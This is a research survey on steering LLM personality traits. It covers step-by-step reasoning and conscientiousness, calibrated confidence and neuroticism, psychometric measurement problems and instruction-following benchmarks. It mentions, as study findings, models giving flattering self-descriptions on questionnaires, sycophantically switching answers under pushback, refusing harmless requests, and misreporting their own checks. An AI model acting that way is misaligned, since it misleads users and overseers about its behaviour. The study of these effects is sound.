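# Steering Language Model Traits with Step-by-Step Reasoning and Calibrated Confidence

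## The two proposals and the ideas behind them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word fragment at a time, basing each fragment on all the text before it. Each model's text tends to have its own manner, which might be terse and orderly or full of apologies. Researchers describe these differences with terms psychologists use for similar differences among people, and they hope developers or users can change a model's manner deliberately.

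This report examines two proposals for steering a language model's traits. The first is that prompting a model to reason step by step makes it behave more conscientiously. The second is that calibrating a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right makes its output less neurotic. Neither involves telling the model what personality to adopt. Developers already use both techniques to get better or more trustworthy answers, and any change in traits would be a by-product.

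Nobody appears to have published a study that directly tests either proposal by applying the technique and measuring its effect on the model's behavior. The case for each has to come from separate work on personality measurement, reasoning and calibration, and much depends on whether those findings can be combined.

Step-by-step reasoning outwardly resembles conscientiousness, since a model that writes a plan and intermediate results before its answer looks like a person who plans a job, works through it in order and checks the result. Calibrated confidence resembles composure. "I'm about 70 per cent sure it was 1932" sounds calmer than "I'm so sorry, I might have this completely wrong", and it also gives the reader more information.

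A model's text can resemble that of a conscientious or neurotic person, but the resemblance doesn't show what produced it, so two cautious terms are useful. "Conscientiousness-like behaviour" means observable care in a model's work, such as planning, checking, following instructions and finishing the task. "Neuroticism-like output" means text that expresses worry, distress, self-criticism or unstable emotion. Neither term implies that the model has an inner trait or feelings.

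### The Big Five and its facets

The Big Five is a model of human personality with five dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists derived them using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which ratings vary together. For instance, people who call themselves tidy also tend to call themselves reliable, so a single dimension can cover both. Each dimension is a continuous scale, and some questionnaires reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) applies the framework to language models but notes that it is incomplete and contested. A rival model, HEXACO, adds a sixth dimension, honesty-humility.

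Psychologists split each of the five broad traits into narrower facets. The Revised NEO Personality Inventory, a long-established questionnaire, has six facets per trait. Soto and John use three in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*.

The BFI-2 divides conscientiousness into organization, productiveness and responsibility. *New wine in an old bottle?*, a paper on the related idea of grit, explains these facets as a preference for order and structure, diligence in pursuing goals, and commitment to duties. The items are everyday self-descriptions, such as "Is persistent, works until the task is finished" in the copy hosted by UC San Diego. The NEO inventory has a further facet called deliberation, which Brouwer, van Zon and colleagues (2020) describe in *Personality as a Resource for Labor Market Participation* as being cautious, deliberate and considerate. Writing out steps resembles deliberation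 more than any other facet, but the BFI-2 has no separate scale for it, so a researcher who tested the first proposal with the BFI-2 alone could miss the change the proposal predicts.

The NEO facets of neuroticism are anxiety, angry hostility, depression, self-consciousness, impulsiveness and vulnerability. The BFI-2 calls the trait negative emotionality, and its facets are anxiety, depression and emotional volatility. *From health to harm*, a study of obsessive healthy eating that used the scale, gives "I am often worried" as a sample item for anxiety.

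Only some of this carries over to text. The matches in the right-hand column below are inferences from the human definitions, not a validated scale.

| Facet | In people | Nearest counterpart in a model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Thinking before acting | A plan or reasoning that precedes the answer |
| Organization | Preference for order and structure | Steps in a sensible order, consistent names and formats |
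| Productiveness | Diligence in pursuing goals | Every part of a long task completed |
| Responsibility | Commitment to duties | Instructions followed, including those given early on |
| Anxiety | Unreasonable worry and tension | Worry out of proportion to the facts |
| Depression | Guilt, sadness, despondency | Self-criticism, hopeless wording |
| Self-consciousness | Proneness to shame, unease in company | Repeated apology |
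| Hostility, volatility | Anger, changeable moods | Irritable wording, abrupt changes of tone |
| Vulnerability | Susceptibility to stress | Replies that fall apart when a user pushes back |
| Impulsiveness | Acting on cravings and urges | Little, except perhaps answering before using all of the question |

The conscientiousness rows are more reliable because a reader can check most of them against the task, for example by seeing whether the model followed the word limit. Still, some parts of the human trait, such as keeping a tidy desk, don't apply to a model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism in *BIG5-CHAT* of prompts such as "You are the life of the party", since language models do not attend parties.

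They also point to evidence that is easier to collect, the words people use. Drawing on earlier research into personality and language, they associate conscientiousness with achievement-oriented words and neuroticism with frequent negative emotion words. Word choice is a reasonable guide to neuroticism-like output, which consists of wording, but a poor guide to conscientiousness-like behaviour, because a model can write "I will carefully verify each figure" and then verify nothing.

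Impulsiveness poses a separate problem because its definition partly overlaps with that of conscientiousness. *Interaction between personality traits and cerebrospinal fluid biomarkers of Alzheimer’s disease pathology*, a medical study that lists the NEO facets, describes impulsiveness as acting on urges rather than delaying gratification. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), a paper on steering a model's traits from the inside, includes the capacity to delay gratification under conscientiousness, along with planning and reflecting on consequences before acting. An intervention aimed at one trait could therefore change the other's score without any real side effect.

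### Reasoning in steps

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write intermediate reasoning steps before its answer. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits the method to several earlier papers, among them two from 2022, by Wei and colleagues and by Kojima and colleagues. Wei's group put worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. Kojima's group found a shorter route and simply added an instruction to think step by step. A prompt of the shorter kind might read:

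> A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When does it arrive? Work through the problem step by step before you give the answer.

Without the last sentence, a model may give a final time immediately. With it, the model might first add two hours to get 11:40, then add 35 minutes to get 12:15. The intermediate result matters because, once written, "11:40" is part of the input for every later word, so the model can build on it instead of producing the final time in one step.

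That gives the first proposal a mechanism for one part of conscientiousness, working through a task in order, but not for another part, checking the work. A model can make a mistake in its second step and carry it through to the end, and "step by step" doesn't include an instruction to go back and look for mistakes. A user could add "and double-check your work", but that is an instruction to be careful, which is close to a trait prompt (an instruction to act as someone high or low in a named trait). A researcher who used the longer wording could no longer tell whether the steps or the added instruction had caused any change in the model's behavior.

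A reasoning model needs no such request. Its developers have trained it to produce extended reasoning before it answers, often in a separate block that the user may not see, so the train question on its own is enough of a prompt:

> A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When does it arrive?

This changes what a test of the first proposal can compare. On an older chat model, the researcher can run the same task with and without the instruction. A reasoning model produces the steps either way, so it makes more sense to vary the reasoning budget, which is the amount of reasoning text the model may write before it answers. The proposal then becomes a claim about more reasoning versus less, and testing that claim could give a different result.

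### Stated confidence and calibration

Verbalized confidence is the probability of being right that a model states in words or numbers. Getting it takes one extra sentence:

> In what year did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open? Give your answer, then state how likely it is to be correct, from 0 to 100 per cent.

A model's self-reported confidence score is generated text, produced in the same way as its answer. It may not match other signs of confidence. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this score from persistence, which is whether the model keeps its answer when prompted to reconsider. Researchers can also look at the probabilities the model assigns internally to the words it writes.

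Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Suppose a model gives its confidence as 80 per cent on a hundred different questions. It is well calibrated at that level if about eighty of those answers are right, overconfident if only fifty are, and underconfident if all hundred are. Calibration can therefore be judged only over many answers. It also differs from accuracy. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time and gives its confidence as 40 per cent is better calibrated than one that is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives 100 per cent.

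A prompt can ask for calibration:

> Give your answer and your confidence in it. Say 70 per cent only if you expect to be right on about seven out of ten questions like this one.

Asking a model for calibrated confidence doesn't guarantee it, though. A developer who wants the model's stated confidence to match its accuracy has to check its answers against known ones and correct the confidence figures. If answers marked "90 per cent" are right 70 per cent of the time, the simplest correction is to replace 90 with 70 whenever it appears.

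The second proposal is plausible for only one of the two kinds of method that "calibration" covers. Correcting the stated confidence number after the model has finished writing leaves the rest of the reply unchanged, including any apologies. Calibration can affect neuroticism-like output only if it changes the wording, whether through the prompt, through training or by suppressing certain phrases as the model writes.

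### Neuroticism, hedging and low confidence

The second proposal also tends to conflate low confidence, hedging and neuroticism-like output, which often appear in the same sentence. Low confidence is a small stated probability of being right. Hedging is wording that signals doubt, whether or not the doubt is warranted. Neuroticism-like output expresses distress. Each can occur without the others, as a few possible answers to the bridge question show.

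The answer "1932, though I'd put that at only 30 per cent" expresses low confidence without distress. It is well calibrated if the model is right on about three in ten such answers. "It would perhaps be fair to suggest that the bridge may have opened around 1932" is heavily hedged, but the same model might give 95 per cent if asked for a number. "It was 1932, I'm certain, and I feel terrible that I didn't say so sooner" expresses both distress and full confidence.

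Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Personality Construct Definitions*, describe the anxiety facet of human personality as "unreasonable worry, tension, and apprehension". The word "unreasonable" excludes doubt that fits the evidence. A model's reply that it doesn't know the dosage of an unfamiliar drug is useful information, and a grader who marks the reply as anxious has made a mistake.

The mistake would matter most with an overconfident model. Calibrating such a model lowers the confidence it states, and if its wording changes to match, its replies will express more doubt. A grader who counts doubt as neuroticism would then report that calibration had made the model more neurotic. With an underconfident model, the same grader would report a success, though calibration had only removed some needless hedges. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), which studies models acting under trait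 prompts, separately scores high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones. Any test of the second proposal would need to do the same, and to measure distress separately from both.

Much neuroticism-like output has no right answer, so there is no fact for a probability to match. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) gives an example in which a friend's slow reply "could easily trigger anxiety and worry". Calibration could plausibly affect how a model talks about its own possible errors. Persistence under questioning is worth watching for the same reason, since a model that abandons a correct answer when first asked "are you sure?" looks rattled. It is much harder to see how calibration would affect irritability, sadness or worry about a friend.

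### What an intervention must do

The claim that either technique steers a trait is stronger than the claim that it changes some answers. The stronger claim should meet five conditions to be justified.

1. The intended trait shifts in the predicted direction, compared with the same model on the same tasks without the intervention. For step-by-step prompting, a fair comparison also includes answers of similar length without reasoning, because a grader may take length for care.

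2. The other traits stay roughly where they were. A model that sounds less anxious only because it has become curt has lost agreeableness along with the neuroticism. Some movement between conscientiousness and neuroticism is to be expected, given the overlap over impulse control.

3. Behaviour changes as well as self-description. A self-report score, which comes from a model's own answers to a personality questionnaire, can move while the model's work stays the same. Li and colleagues raise a related worry about trait prompts, whose wording often comes from the same questionnaires that researchers then use to measure the result. The two proposals have an advantage here, since neither "step by step" nor a request for a percentage repeats a questionnaire item.

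4. The effect survives rewording and time. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing LLMs*, separate consistency, which is whether similar inputs give similar outputs, from stability, which is whether a result persists after changes to the model or its settings. An effect that depends on one phrasing of the prompt, or on the order of the options in a questionnaire, fails on consistency. One that fades twenty turns into a conversation would be of little use to anybody running a chatbot.

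5. Accuracy does not fall. A model can look conscientious by writing long plans and getting the answer wrong. It can also look perfectly calibrated by giving poor answers with suitably low confidence, so a good calibration score is no protection against this failure.

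## How conscientiousness and neuroticism are measured in language models

Researchers have to measure a model's behaviour and its self-description separately to show that an intervention changes both. They can give the model a personality questionnaire, have a judge rate text the model has written, or set it a task and record what it does. These methods often give conflicting results. The questionnaire is the most common and requires the fewest resources, but it also has the most evidence against it.

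### Asking the model about itself

Each questionnaire item comes with a scale for agreement. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, put items to models with a prompt much like this one:

> How far do you agree with the statement below? Answer from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), giving only the number. Statement: I keep going until the job is done.

If the model answers 4 to an item that describes conscientiousness, it gets 4 points towards that trait. Agreeing with an item such as "I often leave jobs half finished" counts against conscientiousness, so the researcher subtracts the answer from 6, which turns a 2 into a 4. The trait score is the average over all the trait's items after this reversal. Neuroticism is scored the same way, with "I worry a lot" left as it stands and "I stay calm under pressure" reversed.

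Reverse scoring guards against a tendency to agree with every item. A model that answers 5 to everything scores 5 on the first item and 1 on the second, which average to an uninformative 3. Reverse scoring doesn't correct for a model that always picks the more flattering answer. That model answers 5 to the first item and 1 to the second, and because the 1 is reversed to a 5, its average is a perfect 5.

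A single answer is also unreliable because the same model may give a different number on the next run. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gave each model every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) presented the scale in both directions and averaged the answers, because models are sensitive to the order of the options.

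### Rating its text and recording its choices

A judge, either a person or another language model, reads what the model wrote and scores it for a trait. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, gave nine models short real-world scenarios and had GPT-4 and Llama3-70b rate the open-ended answers from 1 to 5. The two raters agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Their ratings didn't always match the models' descriptions of themselves on the questionnaire. For extraversion, Mixtral-8x7b scored 2 on the questionnaire and 5 from the judges.

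Agreement between two language models is limited evidence that their ratings are accurate, because they may share a bias. To check for this, Contreras had 151 people and three language models rate text from 25 models. The human and model judges agreed moderately about how the 25 models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. But the model judges' ratings of how much a model padded its answers correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. This matters for the first proposal because writing out steps makes text longer. Length barely affected the model judges' ratings of how responsive a model was, so the bias may be confined to some traits. Contreras didn't have anyone rate conscientiousness.

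Tasks need no judge because they record something countable, such as whether the model changed its answer after a user disagreed. The difficulty is in interpreting the result. A model that takes a large gamble in a card game may be bold or may have miscalculated the odds, and the count is the same in both cases.

### The Personality Illusion

Han and colleagues made the most direct comparison between questionnaire scores and tasks, using 18 models, none of which was a reasoning model. Six were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and six were the same models after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The other six were larger assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model.

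In the first part of the study, Han and colleagues examined where stable trait scores come from. Each small model answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals. They ran each item three times at every combination of three system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and three temperatures (settings for how random the output is), which gave 27 outputs per item.

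The instruction-tuned models scored about one standard deviation lower on neuroticism than the base models. They scored higher on openness and agreeableness, with no reliable change in conscientiousness. Their Big Five answers varied about 40 per cent less. The traits correlated roughly as they do in people, with self-regulation rising alongside conscientiousness and falling as neuroticism rose. Taken alone, the questionnaire results suggest that instruction tuning gives a model something like a stable personality.

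The second part tested that conclusion on all 12 tuned models with tasks adapted from psychology. In the risk-taking task, each model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. It was told that good cards earned points and that a bad card lost points and ended the game. In the social bias task, each model assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups.

In the honesty task, the model first answered a factual question in one word and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. It then saw its answer again and rated its confidence a second time. The gap between the first rating and actual accuracy measured overconfidence, and the gap between the two ratings measured inconsistency. In the sycophancy task, the model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then was given the same dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The sycophancy score was how often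 the model switched its answer.

For most pairs of traits and tasks, human studies indicate whether people who score higher on the trait should show more or less of the behaviour. Conscientious people, for example, tend to take fewer risks. Han and colleagues checked how often the models' self-reported traits predicted behaviour in the same direction as in people, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance.

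| Trait | Associations in the human direction | Associations that were significant | Significant ones in the human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 50% | 31.7% | 42.1% |
| Conscientiousness | 52% | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Extraversion | 58% | 20.0% | 54.6% |
| Agreeableness | 62% | 26.7% | 75.0% |
| Neuroticism | 45% | 18.2% | 30.0% |
| Self-regulation | 55% | 20.0% | 58.0% |

Overall, about 24 per cent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those were in the same direction as in humans. Neuroticism had the lowest agreement, but the uncertainty interval for every trait included 50 per cent, so the ranking of the traits means little. It is safer to conclude that none of the scores reliably predicted behaviour.

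Some of the individual results bear on the two proposals. Conscientious people tend to be less overconfident, but among the 12 models, those with higher conscientiousness scores were more overconfident. In people, neuroticism is associated with deferring to others' opinions, but models with higher neuroticism scores were less sycophantic. The only result that favours a link between neuroticism and calibration was weak. Models with higher neuroticism scores were somewhat more overconfident, as the human studies would predict, but the association was not statistically significant. With so many pairings, a few would look significant by chance, so none of these results is strong evidence on its own.

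The larger models agreed with the human direction more often, at 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B, compared with 43 to 50 per cent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only the Qwen3 235B result was clearly above chance. It remains possible that self-description comes to match behaviour more closely as models improve, and all these models are now old.

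In the third part, Han and colleagues prompted models to adopt traits, for instance to be "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", using three styles of prompt from earlier research. They then measured sycophancy and self-reported agreeableness, and estimated how well each score predicted whether the model had received the trait prompt. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by about 52 (β = 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03 (β = 0.03), which was not significant.

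Across the three prompt styles, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and was significant in some cases, so it is fairer to say there was little effect than none. A second trait prompt, which told models to be disciplined and goal-oriented, raised self-reported conscientiousness even more than self-reported self-regulation. It had no significant effect on risk-taking in any of the three styles.

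A prompt that almost explicitly asked for conscientiousness changed the conscientiousness score but did not change how the model played the card game, so a higher score after step-by-step prompting would be weak evidence for the first proposal. This result matters less for the second proposal, which concerns a model's wording, because trait prompts do change wording. In the scenario test that Li and colleagues ran, one type of trait prompt pushed the judges' ratings close to 5 for every trait.

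Each task called for a number, a single word or a list, with no explanation. None let a model plan, check its work or abandon a long job halfway, so the tasks don't cover most of what conscientiousness-like behaviour means. They would also need rewriting to test step-by-step prompting.

### Whether better questions would help

One objection to these results is that the Big Five predicts specific acts poorly even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that correlations between a broad trait and a specific act rarely exceed 0.20 in humans. People might therefore do only slightly better than the models on the same test.

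This follow-up from the same group compared Big Five questions with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that an intention to do a specific thing is a good predictor of doing it. For example, a Big Five question might be about being cautious in general, while the matching new question was about turning over cards carefully in this game. The researchers gave 11 models both kinds of question before tasks like those in the earlier study.

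When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do for people. Their average correlation with behaviour was 0.40 after the researchers excluded the social bias task, where the theory doesn't predict a match. The best Big Five trait for each task had a correlation of 0.06 or 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

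Most of that success disappeared when the task came in a separate conversation from the questionnaire. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Nine of the 11 models no longer showed a reliable positive correlation, including Qwen3 235B, which had done best in the earlier study and dropped from 0.72 to −0.14. The correlations probably fell because, in a shared conversation, a model's answers to the questionnaire stay in its input and work as a prompt, so the questionnaire partly creates the behaviour it seems to predict.

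The figure for honesty fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53. The honesty questions were about the model's attitude to giving calibrated confidence, and the behaviour measured was how it handled confidence on factual questions. The result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a quick check on calibration, although a small subset of the models accounted for much of the remaining relationship.

Contreras instead dropped human traits and wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. The models' answers were very consistent and grouped neatly into five new traits, but they barely matched what people saw in the models' text, with an average correlation of 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6 scored as far less guarded than the average model on these items, but human raters judged it slightly more guarded than average. Only verbosity showed some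 agreement, with a correlation of 0.40, and that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

So vocabulary borrowed from human psychology can't be the whole problem. Training seems able to change how a model describes its general habits without changing the habits themselves.

### Recognizable questions and flattering answers

Song and colleagues looked at why models answer questionnaires so consistently. They built two profiles for each of eight open models. One came from standard questionnaires, including the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a ten-item version. The other came from 104 real queries, such as requests for advice about a friend, each with five possible replies. Earlier research with 681 human raters had found which replies people with particular traits or values identified with. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to write each reply and used this to determine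 which traits its replies favoured.

The long and short questionnaires ranked a model's five traits similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The average correlation between the long questionnaire and the reply-based profile was only 0.26. Correlations over five ranks are very noisy, and the figures for individual models ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, but the average gap between the two correlations was statistically significant. Conscientiousness never ranked higher in a model's replies than in its questionnaire answers.

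The difference was sharper for individual items. In the 44-item questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to explained 49 per cent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with about 9 per cent expected by chance. In the replies, it explained no more than chance. A model that rated itself highly on every agreeableness item showed no general preference for agreeable replies.

The comparison is fair only if the replies relate to the questionnaires, so Song and colleagues checked the human raters and found that people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with. The method is still limited because it tests prewritten replies rather than the model's own and relies on one collection of queries.

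Song and colleagues' preferred explanation is that it is obvious which trait a questionnaire item measures. An item about having "a forgiving nature", for example, is plainly about agreeableness. When asked whether an item measured a given trait, the models scored an average of 0.83 out of 1 on the 44-item questionnaire but only 0.09 on the queries and replies, using a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to hide the trait, turning "is talkative" into a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation that the trait explained fell from 49 to 24 per cent, and it fell in all eight models.

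A model that can identify what a questionnaire item measures can choose the answer that makes the model look good. Psychologists call this social desirability bias, and people show it too. Developers train assistants to be helpful and pleasant, so training also favours the desirable answer. Questionnaire profiles in the study favoured agreeableness over neuroticism. This matches earlier findings, cited by Han and colleagues, that models tend to rate themselves as unusually agreeable and calm.

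A low neuroticism score is hard to interpret. The drop in neuroticism that Han and colleagues found after instruction tuning could mean that tuned models write less anxious text, or only that they have learned to deny anxiety when asked about it. An intervention might likewise change a model's answers about anxiety without making its writing less anxious. A model that reasons before answering a questionnaire might have more room to work out what each item measures, though this is conjecture and these studies did not show it.

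Models may also have seen the items in training, since the Big Five Inventory dates from 1991 and researchers have reprinted it many times. This is a separate problem from recognising what an item measures, because a model can tell that "forgiving" suggests agreeableness without having read the item before. Rewriting the items removes both the obvious word and the familiar sentence, which means that experiment can't show how much each contributed. Han and colleagues argue that exposure doesn't undermine their result, because a model that had merely absorbed the tests should still have trouble producing behaviour to match. That seems right for a finding that behaviour doesn't match test answers, but the argument wouldn't apply to a study that reported an improved score.

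### Tests built for models

One way to avoid test items that are short, abstract and easy to see through is to give the model a situation and ask it to choose what to do. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind, called TRAIT, in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* They took 71 items from two human questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory and one for narcissism and other antisocial traits. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions, then into 8,000 scenarios with the help of a large database of everyday situations.

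The item "I'm outgoing and sociable", for example, was turned into a scenario in which a user walks to clear their mind and finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful. The model chooses between four pieces of advice, two typical of high extraversion and two typical of low extraversion. The score is based on the probabilities the model assigns to the four options, averaged over two orderings of the options. Two psychology professionals who judged a sample of 200 items correctly identified the high and low options 97.5 per cent of the time.

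TRAIT reduced some practical problems with the Big Five Inventory. In open-ended answers, eight models refused 53.9 per cent of the inventory's items and 3.1 per cent of TRAIT's. Reversing the order of the options changed 62 per cent of answers on the inventory and 33.5 per cent on TRAIT. Rewording affected both tests about equally, so TRAIT is still sensitive to phrasing.

It also exposed a difficulty for both proposals. GPT-4 scored 93 out of 100 for conscientiousness and 24 for neuroticism, and the other assistants had similar profiles. Step-by-step prompting has little room to raise the first score, and calibration has little room to lower the second, so a real improvement might not show. Lee and colleagues also had trouble pushing assistants the other way. Prompts for high neuroticism produced an average score of 72.3, compared with 85.6 for high-score prompts across all the traits,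 and low conscientiousness was hard to elicit too. A researcher who wanted a careless or anxious model as a starting point might struggle to get one by prompting.

TRAIT measures what a model recommends, and a model can recommend finishing a report on time and then leave out half the report. Scenarios also don't necessarily measure the same thing as direct questions. Contreras wrote both kinds of item for the same tendencies, and the two resulting rankings of the 25 models were unrelated. That doesn't show which format is wrong, but a result on one can't be substituted for a result on the other.

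### Choosing a measure for each proposal

The first proposal is about careful work, so it should be tested on tasks. A task might give a model eight instructions, one of them easy to forget, and data containing a planted error. The researcher would count how many instructions the finished answer follows and check whether the model caught the error. Scoring only the finished answer keeps a judge from giving credit just for seeing a plan. Long tasks with many requirements would also leave more room for improvement than a questionnaire on which models already score near the top. A self-report score is worth collecting in a separate conversation, mainly to see whether it changes when performance on the tasks doesn't.

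The second proposal has no equivalent count, so ratings are the better choice, as long as people rate at least a sample and the raters don't know which replies came from the calibrated model. Raters should score distress separately from hedging. Some of the replies should be to users who challenge the model, because it is unlikely to sound anxious when answering a calm factual question.

Counting apologies and worried words would be a useful cross-check, but only after comparing the counts with human ratings. Contreras counted phrases associated with refusal, but discarded the measure because people rated the models that used more of them as less guarded.

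Such a test can also use the honesty task from *The Personality Illusion* to check that calibration has improved, but neuroticism needs a separate measure. If better calibration counted as lower neuroticism, the second proposal would be true by definition.

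## Whether step-by-step prompting makes a model work more carefully

Step-by-step reasoning adds plans, doubts and second looks to a model's output, which look like careful work but don't always improve the final answer. In several experiments, models that reasoned first broke instructions they followed when answering directly.

### How a written step helps

A model makes one pass through all its layers for each word fragment, or token, it writes. If it has to answer a hard question in one word, it can do very little computation, and writing intermediate steps lets it do more. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, adds that the written steps serve as external memory. In a counting task, for example, one component of a model attends to the words "Step 4" to write "Step 5".

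*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) expresses the process as a product of probabilities. For a question q, the probability that a model writes the steps s₁ to sₙ is

P(s₁ | q) × P(s₂ | s₁, q) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, q)

and the model then produces its answer with a probability that depends on the question and all n steps. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a correct step from a wrong one, which is why an early mistake can carry through to the end.

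Step-by-step prompting gives the model three ways to work more carefully. It can split a task into parts small enough to get right, restate a requirement just before it matters, and compare a draft with the instructions before giving its final answer.

Some of the benefit has nothing to do with care, though. According to *Opening the Black Box*, models have solved complex reasoning tasks while writing only dots in place of steps, so the extra passes through the model can help even when the text is meaningless. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also argues, from theory, that reasoning doesn't have to be understandable to people to improve accuracy. A better answer is therefore weak evidence that the model worked through the steps it wrote.

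*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) suggests that long reasoning may also make a model more likely to overlook something the user asked for, because it puts more text between the request and the final answer.

### Four ways to ask

"Think step by step" is the least specific request. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it improves results on many benchmarks, but often by less than a task-specific prompt does. More specific requests add different things to the model's input.

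| Request | Example wording | What it adds to the input | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | "Think step by step." | Intermediate results | Any mention of requirements or checking |
| Plan first | "Write a short plan, then carry it out." | An order of work | A comparison of the result with the plan |
| Checklist | "List every requirement, then write the answer." | The requirements again, closer to the answer | A look at the finished draft |
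| Check and revise | "Write a draft, compare it with each requirement, then correct it." | The draft and a verdict on each requirement | Any guarantee that the verdicts are right |

Only the bare request is a clean test of the first proposal, since the others are closer to trait prompts, but they may be more useful in practice. A small invented task shows the difference a check can make:

> Write a notice telling staff that we will clean the office fridge on Friday. Use exactly two sentences, include the word "label" and don't use any commas. Think step by step.

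A model might reason that the notice should give the day first and then ask people to label their food. It might then write:

> We will clean the office fridge on Friday. Please label anything you want to keep, or we will throw it out.

The steps took care of the content and the order, but there is a comma in the second sentence. Now suppose the prompt ends with the check-and-revise wording instead. With the draft in its input, the model can go through the requirements one at a time. The notice has two sentences and includes "label", but it has a comma after "keep", so the model rewrites it:

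> We will clean the office fridge on Friday. Please label anything you want to keep because we will throw out the rest.

When checking the notice, the model could miss the comma and write "no commas: correct". It could also fix the notice but then add "Done, I've removed the comma", which breaks the rule again because it contains a comma. Researchers have seen both kinds of failure.

### Instruction following

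*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with and without a prompt to reason step by step on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose requirements can depend on one another, so failing one can mean failing several.

Step-by-step prompting lowered the scores of 13 out of 14 models on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench. The table shows some of the IFEval results as percentages of requirements met. The last column shows results when the model also reviewed and adjusted its reasoning and draft answer.

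| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 74.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 55.6 |

The loss was tiny for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and severe for Llama 3 8B. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the effect may be smaller in newer ones.

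Li and colleagues also read the outputs to see what had changed. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON (a strict data format), and with odd requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model focused on content and missed a simple word limit, or when it added something seemingly helpful that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in a reply meant to be entirely in another language. The models also gave less attention to the words stating the requirements as they wrote their answers. This fits the idea that reasoning puts distance between the request and the answer, but it doesn't prove that the lost attention caused the failures.

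On IFEval, the review step recovered much of the performance lost to step-by-step prompting. Of the 13 models with published scores, 10 did better with the review step than with plain step-by-step prompting, and seven of them did better than when they answered directly. On ComplexBench, the review step made most models worse. Reviewing seems to work best when the model can check each requirement separately.

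Another remedy used a trained classifier to decide whether the model should reason. This raised Llama 3 8B's IFEval score to 69.7 per cent, higher than with the review step but still lower than when the model answered directly.

Prompting a model to reason changes the wording of the task as well as the amount of reasoning. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided this problem by turning the thinking mode of Qwen3 models on or off while keeping the model and task prompt the same. Only the final answer counted towards the IFEval score.

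Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which a model met every requirement, but only by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points across five model sizes. The net change was small even though 10 to 20 per cent of prompts switched between pass and fail. For the 14-billion-parameter model, 4.8 per cent of prompts changed from fail to pass with thinking, and 5.4 per cent changed from pass to fail.

Senthil Kumar found that thinking raised scores by an average of 5.3 points on requirements that involve counting or coordinating parts of the whole answer. It lowered them by 8.5 points on requirements that depend on exact form, where one stray comma means failure. He sorted the requirements into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so some pattern was bound to appear. But the same pattern appeared in all four of the Hunyuan models he tested afterwards, with gains of 10.6 to 20.1 points for coordination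 and losses of 5.3 to 9.6 points for exact form.

Much of the loss comes from longer answers, which leave more room for small slips. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss on exact form shrank to about 2 points, while the gain on coordination stayed at around 4.

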